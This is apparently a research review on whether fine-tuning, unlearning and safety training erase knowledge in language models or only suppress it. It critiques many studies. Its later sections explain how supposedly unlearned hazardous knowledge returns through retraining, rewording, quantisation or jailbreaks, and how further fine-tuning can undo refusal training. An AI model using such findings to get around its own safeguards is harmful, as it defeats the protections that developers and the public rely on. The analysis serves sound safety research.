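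Jiang and colleagues used function vectors to intervene on which task a model performs. They gave a model prompts with worked examples, found the ten attention heads that mattered most for the answer, and added up those heads' average outputs at the last token. The resulting vector represents the task, and adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform that task without examples. Adding the original model's HellaSwag vector to a fine-tuned model raised the score by 7.3 points on average. In another test, subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1.

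The subtraction is better evidence that the skill survived, because it removes something new and supplies nothing from the original model. The 7.3 points are an upper limit, since the researchers tried the addition at five layers and reported the best result. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them. But even after the subtraction, the score was well below those of the original models, which all scored at least 57.9. The researchers also mostly used LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a small number of directions and may make overwriting less likely.

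Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, found a more visible bias in models that answer questions about images. They trained LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, to count objects, then asked it to caption pictures. Some versions gave counts instead, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". The researchers measured the bias as the probability the model gave to number words while writing captions. Across training steps and methods, it rose closely with the performance lost on eight other benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.84).

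Longer training could increase both the bias and the damage without one causing the other. A comparison of training methods is more informative. When Zhu and colleagues penalised changes to the model's output distribution during training, the model learned to count with little bias towards numbers and kept its other skills. The penalty may also have protected those skills in ways unrelated to the bias, but the result fits their view that much of the forgetting is a bias in how the model answers.

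The damage also depended on which weights the researchers trained. The table gives results for LLaVA-OneVision, averaged over three orderings of five new tasks.

| Trained part of the language model | Average gain on each new task | Change on the eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| MLP layers | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP layers, except the matrix that writes to the residual stream | +30.5 | −2.1 |
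| Attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing one matrix in each MLP layer prevented most of the loss and barely reduced learning. That matrix determines what the layer writes, so the result suggests that much of the harm came from changes in the layers' output rather than damage to how they detect features. The pattern was weaker in a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, which lost 7.7 points even when only the attention layers changed.

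Some of the lost performance returned when the researchers trained the model on a different task. A bias towards numbers would explain this, because training on a task with other kinds of answers would reduce the bias.

### Losing mathematics by imitating another model

A bias in style can do more harm than a bias towards particular words, because a language model solves hard problems by writing out its reasoning. In May 2026, researchers reported what happens when a "student" model trains on a different "teacher" model's answers to ordinary chat requests. The students included Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

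The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on an instruction-following test. Some did much worse on competition mathematics, especially the harder problems. An MMLU answer takes a single token, while a mathematics problem usually takes a long chain of steps. Removing the few simple mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference.

Qwen models got worse even when they imitated Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger, so copying weaker teachers can't be the whole explanation. Nor does the harm seem to come only from improbable text disrupting the student's weights. Training on lists of numbers written by the teacher did much less harm than training on its chat answers, even though the lists were harder for the student to predict.

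The researchers also considered whether the training had in effect added noise to the weights. They trained students on a mixture of their own earlier answers, with prompts that specified mode A, and the teacher's answers, with prompts that specified mode B. Afterwards, the students were worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A. Both modes use the same weights, so the training had not destroyed the ability.

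Their preferred explanation is that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. For example, Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and formulas, but they stopped after imitating a small Llama model. Training the student a little further on chat answers it had written before the damage usually restored most of its mathematics score. These answers were unrelated to the test problems, so they are very unlikely to have retaught it mathematics.

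Starting the student's answer with a passage from its original answer also helped. The passage could give away part of the solution, but that doesn't fully explain the gain, because the same passages helped Llama models much less. In models with a separate reasoning mode, training only on final answers did less damage, presumably because the model could still reason in its own way.

Student models trained on their own answers rewritten in a pirate's voice lost almost no performance, except on the instruction-following test. An unfamiliar voice is therefore not enough to cause the damage. If style is responsible, it must be a deeper aspect of style than vocabulary, such as how the model breaks a problem into steps and checks them.

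The researchers gave a damaged Qwen model and the original model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gap between the models narrowed as the number of attempts grew, but it did not close. The narrowing is only modest evidence that the skill survived, since extra attempts help most with problems a model seldom solves, and the stronger model has fewer of those. The remaining gap could mean that some of the skill was gone, or that the old style had become too rare to appear in 64 attempts.

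Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, restored the skill in some models but not reliably. Its failures are hard to interpret because it can only strengthen good answers that the model already sometimes produces.

Most of these experiments used LoRA. When the researchers trained all the weights, the Qwen models still recovered fully after training on their own answers, but Llama 70B stayed impaired. The researchers also could not confine Llama 70B's losses to mode B. Of the models in the study, it is the most likely to have suffered real damage to the skill, although longer retraining might have repaired it.

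A later project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that mixing the student model's own outputs into the training data can prevent most of this kind of damage.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so training mostly changes how often it does things it can already do. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods in Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, the model kept more of its other skills after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

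The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as

E_x [ KL(π_0 ‖ π) ]

where π_0 and π are the output distributions of the original and fine-tuned models, x is a prompt from the new task, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the language models, a curve based on this number accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

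They tested the idea more strictly in a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could reach full accuracy in many ways. The researchers had also trained it to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it forgot. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They then worked out which correct labels would change the network's answers least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, which indicates that forgetting depended on the answers the network learned to give rather than on the training algorithm.

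*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar explanation by analysing a simple linear classifier. Supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because it also fits the arbitrary choices among equally good answers in the examples. Under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning does not introduce such preferences, because it rewards all good answers equally.

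The learning rate matters as well as the choice of method. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general capabilities from supervised fine-tuning. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, higher learning rates deepened the temporary collapse, so some of the forgetting that a lower rate prevents might have reversed anyway.

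These comparisons explain how much a model's scores fall, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning better preserves the mechanisms behind the old skills or only keeps them in use.

### What circuit overlap measures

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. For the original model and each fine-tuned one, they trained a separate mask to select the attention heads the model needs to answer chemistry questions. Circuit overlap is the share of the original model's selected heads that are selected again after fine-tuning. After two passes over the data, the overlap was 59.0% for supervised fine-tuning and 72.5% for reinforcement learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning forgets less because it preserves more of the original circuit.

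However, they measured the circuit for the new task. A model that is learning chemistry can be expected to change how it answers chemistry questions, and this need not affect the heads it uses for common sense or programming. To link overlap with forgetting, the researchers would have to find the circuit for a skill the model had lost. They state that the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skills, but they publish no scores for the benchmarks they used to test this.

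The original circuit is also so large, at 297 heads or 51.6% of the model's total, that two unrelated selections of that size would share about half their heads by chance. The table compares the observed overlap with chance, using a second pair of overlap figures from the same work for which the circuit sizes are available.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit after training | about 265 | about 296 |
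| Overlap with the original circuit | 52% | 68% |
| Overlap expected from a random selection of that size | 46% | 51% |

Reinforcement learning still has an advantage after this correction, but the supervised model's overlap is only six points above chance. The search may pick a somewhat different set of heads each time, because more than one set can account for the same behavior. This is a more likely explanation for the low overlap than fine-tuning having replaced nearly the whole circuit, which is hard to believe of a model that could already answer some science questions. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would show how much overlap to expect when nothing has been lost.

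Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe training the supervised model first and then continuing from it with reinforcement learning, which would make the two models successive stages rather than alternatives. If so, some heads dropped out of the circuit during supervised training and came back during further training on the same subject. Heads that return so easily were probably still working, or close to it, when the search left them out, so a low overlap is poor evidence that supervised training overwrote anything.

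Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that their model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model's outputs than the supervised one. They measured this divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule applies to divergence on the new task, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the rule.

### Facts a model knows but cannot use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied newly learned facts that a model can recall but not use in reasoning. They taught models pairs of facts, such as which gene is expressed in the embryo and which drug targets that gene. They then asked questions that require both facts, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in the embryo. Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the single facts but answered only 12.4% of the chained questions.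 The model had not forgotten the facts, but someone who tested it only on chained questions might conclude that it had never learned them.

The researchers suspected that the facts were in the wrong layers for reasoning. For each question, they copied the model's representation of the entity in the question from one layer to another. Accuracy rose from 0.124 to 0.504. The copied representation came from the same model and the same prompt, so any real gain must come from information the model already had.

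The 0.504 is an upper limit because it comes from the most effective layers, which the researchers identified by checking which patches produced the right answers. Someone who did not know the answers could not choose the layers this way. Keeping the best of many attempts also makes lucky results look like successes. This model has 28 layers, which gives 784 combinations of source and target layer. If each combination had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, choosing the best one separately for each question would make about 54% of the questions seem solved. Choosing one combination for the whole set leaves much less room for luck, but still favours whichever happened to suit those questions.

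In Dai and colleagues' controls, patching in a representation from an unrelated fact gave an accuracy of 0.194, so some of the gain came from just disturbing the model. Asking the model to reason step by step, without any patching, gave 0.390. That is much closer to the best patching result than to the original score, and it required no knowledge of the answers. The model could therefore use many of the facts if it wrote out the intermediate step.

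The researchers also built the repair into training. They chose a middle layer and a later layer in advance, then trained the middle layer's representation of the entity to resemble the later layer's, without showing the model any chained questions. Accuracy on these questions nearly doubled in two smaller Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models. Because this training changes the weights, the gains don't show what the earlier models contained, but they do support the idea that where the facts were stored was part of the problem.

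### Evidence of real overwriting

The clearest sign of lasting loss is the slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments, which continued after they subtracted the shared shift. Each old fact also drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys most resemble its own. These small changes differ from fact to fact, so no single correction can reverse them, and they build up as long as training continues. This was the main damage to facts about group B, whose possible answers were the same as those of the new people.

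The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and tracked real facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded, as in the smaller models. Recall never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not undo it.

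Most of this steady decline was not overwriting, although it looked like it. Palit and colleagues removed the largest single component from the change to each weight matrix, and most of the old facts returned. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. With the invented people, the same edit reversed all of the decline except the slow erosion. A relearning test would be needed to find out whether fine-tuning had erased the eroded facts.

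How much a model overwrites may depend on its capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift in the model's behaviour on the kind of text it first learned from. The paper also reports that training on text the model generated itself can prevent much of this drift, but only if the model has enough capacity for both the old and the new material. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so larger models may reach this limit less often.

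Finding no overwriting does not prove that a skill survived. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting as lost access, because models still gave a high probability to one statement of each forgotten fact. But it acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and does not show that the facts are recoverable.

Even a successful repair can be misleading if it uses the original model. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models on seven tasks and tested each resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points, 55 rose by at least that much and 41 changed by less. They then split the change in each weight matrix into components and kept only the few largest. On average, this recovered 81% of the lost performance and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task.

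The method discards more than half of the components of each change, which returns the weights to their original values in those directions, so it could restore a skill even if fine-tuning had completely destroyed it. The result does show that most of the damage was unnecessary, because the models could do the new task nearly as well without it.

Abro and Tahir repaired their models by keeping the largest components of the update. Palit and colleagues instead removed the largest component, and their repaired models also lost some of the new facts. The harmful part of an update is evidently not always in the same place, so a repair that works for one kind of forgetting could make another worse.

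## Does unlearning remove knowledge or block its use?

Unlearning tries to damage a capability on purpose, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does so by accident. A developer picks a forget set, such as passages about dangerous viruses, and usually a retain set, which represents what the model should still know. Ideally, the result would behave like a retain model, which is one trained without the forget material. Filtering that material out of the pretraining data would come closer to this ideal, but it requires training a new model, so most unlearning methods fine-tune an existing one.

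### What each method trains the model to do

Gradient ascent changes the weights to make the forget set less probable. Nothing in this objective tells the model when to stop, so long training can leave it producing nonsense. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the quantity it minimises as

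loss = −L_forget + α L_retain

Each L is the model's prediction error on one of the two sets, and α sets how much the retain set counts. When α is zero, this is plain gradient ascent.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In unlearning, the preferred answer can be a refusal, and the other can be the fact the model should forget. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the preferred answer and only lowers the probability of the unwanted one. Both methods compare the model with a frozen copy of the original, which limits how far the model drifts from that copy.

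Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's hidden states, the vectors in its residual stream, instead of its answers. It minimises

‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h_0(x_r)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and h_0 is the original model's hidden state at the same layer. The texts x_f and x_r come from the forget and retain sets, u is a fixed random direction, and c scales it. The model learns to produce a meaningless hidden state when it reads about the forbidden topic and to process other text as before.

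None of these objectives measures what the weights still store. A model can make an answer improbable by no longer retrieving it, or by adding a signal that outweighs the answer. Gradient ascent had a similar effect in Kodama and colleagues' two-layer networks, where the encoding of the target clause barely changed.

### Stored content and the signal that calls it up

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that carries the effect of unlearning. They treat each MLP layer as a memory. Its first matrix, W_K, compares the incoming vector x with a set of patterns, and its second matrix, W_V, holds a value vector v_i for each pattern:

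MLP output = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m = f(W_K x)

A value vector is part of the weights and stays the same for every prompt. It raises the logits of certain words, so Hong and colleagues regard it as stored content. The coefficient m_i depends on the prompt and determines how strongly that content enters the residual stream. An unlearned model could fail because its value vectors or coefficients have changed, or because its attention heads no longer move the right information.

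The researchers applied DPO and gradient difference to Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B. They chose ten familiar concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter for Llama and eBay for OLMo, and took the forget sets from OLMo's pretraining data and a replica of Llama's. They then restored one kind of component at a time to its original state, in five consecutive layers, and asked ten questions about each concept. They scored the result with a Knowledge Recovery Score:

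KRS = 1 − (error after restoration / error before restoration)

The error is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and the original model's over the next 30 tokens. A score of 0 means restoration did not help, and 1 means it recovered the original logits.

| Restored part | Knowledge Recovery Score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001, whichever layers were restored |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 |
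| Attention outputs, with the coefficients held at their unlearned values | About 0.08 (Llama) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Attention mattered mainly because restoring it also helped to restore the coefficients in later layers.

The result for value vectors proves little by itself. A value vector affects the output in proportion to its coefficient, so restoring its content would have almost no effect if the coefficient stayed near zero. But restoring the coefficients can recover knowledge only if the unlearned model's own value vectors still hold usable content. Together, the two results support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that training changed how the model retrieves knowledge rather than the knowledge it stores. The evidence is strongest for the last three layers,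 the only ones where restoring the coefficients alone had a large effect. It is weaker for the middle layers, where earlier research found that models recall most facts.

If unlearning works by changing coefficients in late layers, it may also affect other answers that depend on those layers. Hong and colleagues tested four methods and found that the model's answers changed on unrelated questions as well as on the target. They measured change with BLEU, which counts wording shared with the original model's answers, so a correct answer phrased differently would also count as a change.

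### Would the answer have come back anyway?

The restored coefficients came from the original model, which could produce the answer, and a patch so close to the output can supply the answer itself. A score of 0.8 therefore shows that the late value vectors can still express the answer, but not that the unlearned model can retrieve it. Restoring the same coefficients in a retain model would show how much of the score comes from the original model, but Hong and colleagues report no such control.

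Their score also compares logits rather than answers. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the error without changing any probability, so a high score does not guarantee that the model again ranks the right word first.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, included a control of this kind in a test of 12 unlearning methods, though for image classifiers. The classifiers had pretrained on a large image collection and then learned ten classes, and each method tried to remove one class, such as birds. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features of which only a few are active at once. They picked the features most specific to birds and changed each one in the unlearned model:

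new value = h_unlearned + α (h_original − h_unlearned)

Setting α to 1 would restore the original value. Jang and colleagues set it to 10, which overshoots that value. For eight of the twelve methods, accuracy on birds then rose above 80% in at least one of the three layers they tried.

One of those eight was the control, a classifier retrained from the pretrained network on only the other nine classes. The edit still raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survive from pretraining. That could explain why the network still detects birds, but not why it gives "bird" the highest score when no image had trained it to use that output. A push ten times the normal size may be enough to produce the answer in a network that never learned to give it.

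In this test, a high restoration score therefore does not distinguish suppression from erasure, and neither does a low one. Restoration stayed at 0% for the method that resets some of the network's layers. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion, but the features could also have survived in a form that the reset layers do not use.

### Recovering facts that the test does not supply

Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the lost facts and test it on others, as Zheng and colleagues do in their test of ordinary forgetting. Neither group of facts gives any information about the other, so the retraining does not supply the answers.

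The test follows from a strict definition of removal. Suppose Y is the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning process U has removed the answer from the weights θ only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The mutual information I is zero when the new weights contain no information about the answer. Retraining can show that I is above zero, but it cannot prove that I is zero, because a different test might recover information that this one did not.

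The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The target facts included the years of historical events, general knowledge from MMLU, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. For each test, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They considered only unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

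For all three methods, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original scored 65%, for example, 88% of that would be 57%, or about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge still survived, and stronger unlearning did not reliably remove it. On the historical dates, accuracy after retraining remained high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce performance on the retain set to 25%.

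Deeb and Roger checked the method with two experiments on invented birthdays. In the first, a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them, so retraining taught it little about the rest. In the second, they controlled where the knowledge was stored by training only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, although the first half of the layers had not changed, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

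When the researchers taught the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers worked much better. Recovery stayed below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is close to the level of a model that never saw them. RMU still allowed high recovery. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

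RMU also shows that a failed probe is not enough to establish that knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, although people have obtained the supposedly removed knowledge with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions. RMU scrambles the hidden states that a probe reads, so the knowledge can be missing from those states but still be in the weights.

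### Neurons that learn to suppress

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for direct signs of an added suppressing signal. They estimated each neuron's influence on the probability P of the right answer as

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation. If unlearning removes knowledge, positive influences should shrink. If it hides knowledge, negative influences should grow. After most of the methods they tested on Llama 3.2 3B, negative influence had grown more than positive influence had shrunk. With gradient difference, the new suppression appeared mainly in the queries and keys of attention heads, which control where the heads look.

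The choice of probability instead of logits makes this measure hard to trust. If z is the logarithm of the odds of the right answer, then

∂P/∂h = P(1 − P) × ∂z/∂h

When P falls from 0.98 to 0.33, the factor P(1 − P) rises from about 0.02 to 0.22. Every influence, positive or negative, then looks about 11 times as large, even if the neuron's effect on the odds hasn't changed. This inflates the growth of negative influences and hides any decline in positive ones.

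A second test in the same work does not have this problem. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the scores of the right answer and a random wrong one at intermediate layers. A model without the knowledge should score the right answer higher about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the right answer scored higher in only about 20% of comparisons in layers 18 to 27. The model must still have information about which answer is right to score it lower this consistently.

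Yang and colleagues then developed SSIUU, a version of gradient difference that penalises any growth in negative influence. They retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Separately, they trained the unlearned models on 1,000 general instructions. FaithUn contains multiple-choice questions about celebrities, and TOFU contains questions about invented authors. The TOFU scores, which measure overlap with the correct wording, were between 14 and 20 before retraining.

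| Method | FaithUn, after a tenth of the forget set | FaithUn, after general instructions | TOFU, after a tenth of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 49 |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% | 45 |
| DPO | 32% | 15% | 87 |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | Model collapsed |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 88 |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 32 |

The FaithUn scores all start from 0% because the researchers left out questions that the unlearned model had answered correctly by luck. Each question has three options, so a model that just began guessing again would get about a third right. By that standard, none of these Llama models recovered anything from the general instructions, although a Qwen model treated with gradient ascent reached 64%. Several of the percentages are also exact fractions of 19 or 21, so each may come from only about 20 questions.

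SSIUU has the lowest score in every column, which supports the idea that preventing suppression makes removal more thorough, but this is not clear evidence of erasure. A score of 15%, well below chance, could mean that the retrained model mostly kept its wrong answers. On TOFU, its score still rose from 18 to 32, though some of that rise could come from relearning how the answers begin rather than recovering facts, since any shared wording raises the score.

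### Answers blocked by wording

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that unlearning affects the wording of answers more than their content. In TOFU, many answers start with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name itself. The study compared the model's prediction errors on the two parts:

loss ratio = L_template / L_keyword

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the standard phrase faster than the name. The forget set repeated much the same sentences, and suppressing them was an easy way to meet the objective. This explains why training on questions about other authors' names could bring the forgotten names back, since it restored the phrase and the name could follow. But a high ratio does not mean the name was unharmed, because its error may also have risen.

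As a remedy, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The ratio then moved towards 1, and after 50 unlearning steps, training the model on similar questions no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because forgetting took fewer steps.

Questions can be blocked by their wording as well. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much each word x_i of a question x contributes to an answer y:

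C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without x_i, y)

One study tested six unlearning methods on three models. On questions about recent news, the models relied on the same keywords as before unlearning in 70% of cases where they kept the answer, but in only 35% of cases where they lost it.

The researchers then asked the questions again with an instruction to focus on the keywords. On average, this recovered 51.2% of the forgotten answers about news, 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54.4% of those from the biology part of WMDP. The weights stayed the same, and the model always gave its most probable answer.

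These percentages are upper limits on what an ordinary question would reveal, because Zhang and colleagues took the keywords from the original model's correct answers and tried different combinations of them. Several attempts at a four-option question will often include the right answer by chance, so the WMDP figure is the least reliable of the three. The news figure is more convincing, because a model is unlikely to guess an exact pay rise or the amount of stolen data.

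Rewording can also test whether a method blocks knowledge or damages it. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions by how closely the people and things they mention are connected in the source texts. Before unlearning, models answered questions with well-connected names more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The correlation weakened but stayed positive after a method that trains the model to continue the text generically. It became negative (−0.14 to −0.25) after gradient ascent with a penalty for changes elsewhere. Shah and colleagues conclude that the first method suppresses the output while the second disrupts the knowledge itself.

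Their own follow-up experiment, however, suggests that many of the facts were still in the model and that the names in the questions had been keeping it from giving them. They reworded questions with well-connected names to lower the score while keeping the meaning. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the rewording raised the share of correct answers from 37% to 62%.

### Choosing facts by their circuits

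If unlearning often misses the machinery behind a fact, knowing the circuit might help. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, use circuits to predict which facts will resist. They first run unlearning on a dataset to find some facts that are easy to remove and some that are hard, and map the connections behind each group in the original model. They then compare any other fact's circuit with the two:

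difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

The similarities to the easy and hard circuits are s_E and s_H. A score near 0 predicts easy unlearning, and one near 1 predicts resistance.

The researchers used the score to choose new forget sets from TOFU, including a hard one and an easy one, and tried four unlearning methods on them. Effectiveness, which is higher when the answers overlap less with the forgotten text, averaged 57.8 for the standard forget set. It was 14.1 points lower for the hard set and 3.3 points higher for the easy one. Unlearning the hard set also did more damage to other knowledge. The score had almost no correlation with text length, so length does not explain why some facts were harder to unlearn.

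Facts that were easy to unlearn relied more on short connections between early MLP layers, while hard ones used connections between later layers, including some that lead straight to the output. This is a little surprising because Hong and colleagues found that unlearning acts mostly in the last layers, so one might expect facts that depend on those layers to be the easiest to remove. One possible reason is that many facts share the late connections, so training on the retain set protects them.

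However, the effectiveness score depends only on the model's answers, so it does not distinguish silencing a fact from erasing it. A fact that is easy to silence may also be easy to recover. Retraining models that have unlearned the easy and hard sets would show whether a fact's circuit also predicts how easily the fact can be recovered.

### Why rounding can bring knowledge back

Developers often quantise a model before releasing it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.010 and 0.020, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.0120 to 0.0121. The old and new weights both round to 0.010, so the change disappears. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a finding by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues that four-bit quantisation can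 restore up to 83% of supposedly forgotten knowledge.

Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest step between neighbouring values is about 0.00084. They estimate that if unlearning changes all 8 billion weights, it can move each by only about 0.0000022 without harming other knowledge, which is roughly 380 times smaller than that step.

But if all such updates disappeared, the quantised model would be identical to a quantised copy of the original, and all the knowledge would return. Much less of it returned in their own tests with the biology questions from WMDP (see table). SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

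| Method | WMDP, full precision | WMDP, four bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | Not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Some small updates still take effect after quantisation, because some weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that even a tiny change moves them across it. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an update of 1/380 of a rounding step moves about one weight in 380 by a whole step, so the average change stays the same. Quantisation therefore replaces many tiny changes with a few large ones, and how much knowledge returns depends on how well the model's new behaviour survives that noise.

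Sadhu and colleagues designed their own method, MANSU, to make unlearning permanent by concentrating it in a circuit. It estimates which connections matter most for the forbidden answers, selects the ten MLP layers with the largest share, and trains only these, sparing the weights most important for other knowledge. After training, it enlarges every weight change smaller than a rounding step to a full step. This guarantees that the weight changes survive quantisation, but the forgetting may still be lost.

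MANSU's results are close to NPO's, which uses no circuit. Most of the scores fit a test of 300 questions, on which differences of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The drop after quantisation is also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not quantise the original model, and rounding may lower its score too. A good deal of knowledge still remained. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 43% keeps about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. On Qwen 3 8B, MANSU reduced the score only from 80.3% to 61.7%.

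Choosing the right circuit made some difference. Applying the same procedure to a random part of the model of equal size lowered accuracy to 50.0%, compared with 43.0% for the chosen circuit, and reduced general knowledge more. Even so, targeting a random part achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in accuracy.

To check whether the circuit itself is gone, Sadhu and colleagues propose circuit attribution divergence (CAD). They estimate the influence s of each connection in the original circuit, estimate it again after unlearning as s′, and calculate

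CAD = Σ|s − s′| / Σ|s|

Sadhu and colleagues interpret a value near 0 as an intact circuit and a high value as structural erasure, provided that the rest of the model has changed little. MANSU scored 1.143 on the biology questions. But the value would be exactly 1 if every connection had lost its influence, or if every influence had doubled. A value above 1 means that some connections have become stronger or now push the other way. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that reversed signs can produce such values, but still count them as structural change. A reversed circuit is altered, not erased, and may resemble the suppression that Yang and colleagues tried to prevent. Further training might reverse it again, and Sadhu and colleagues do not include resistance to such training among the four properties they require of successful unlearning.

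## Why can a little further training undo safety training?

Safety training usually aims only to stop a model from using its knowledge in harmful ways, while unlearning aims to remove the knowledge. Developers use examples of good answers, preference methods such as DPO, or reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse certain requests or to prefer inoffensive text. The model may still be able to do what it now refuses to do. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make it stop refusing. It can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones afterward, so part of the safeguard remains intact.

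### Toxic language after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO does to toxic language in GPT-2 medium. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then found the 128 MLP value vectors most similar to it. Many of these vectors raise the logits of insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the final residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

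The researchers then applied DPO, using pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of the same sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. The cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout the model, including the toxic value vectors. These vectors fired more weakly because many tiny changes in earlier MLP layers had together shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that trigger them.

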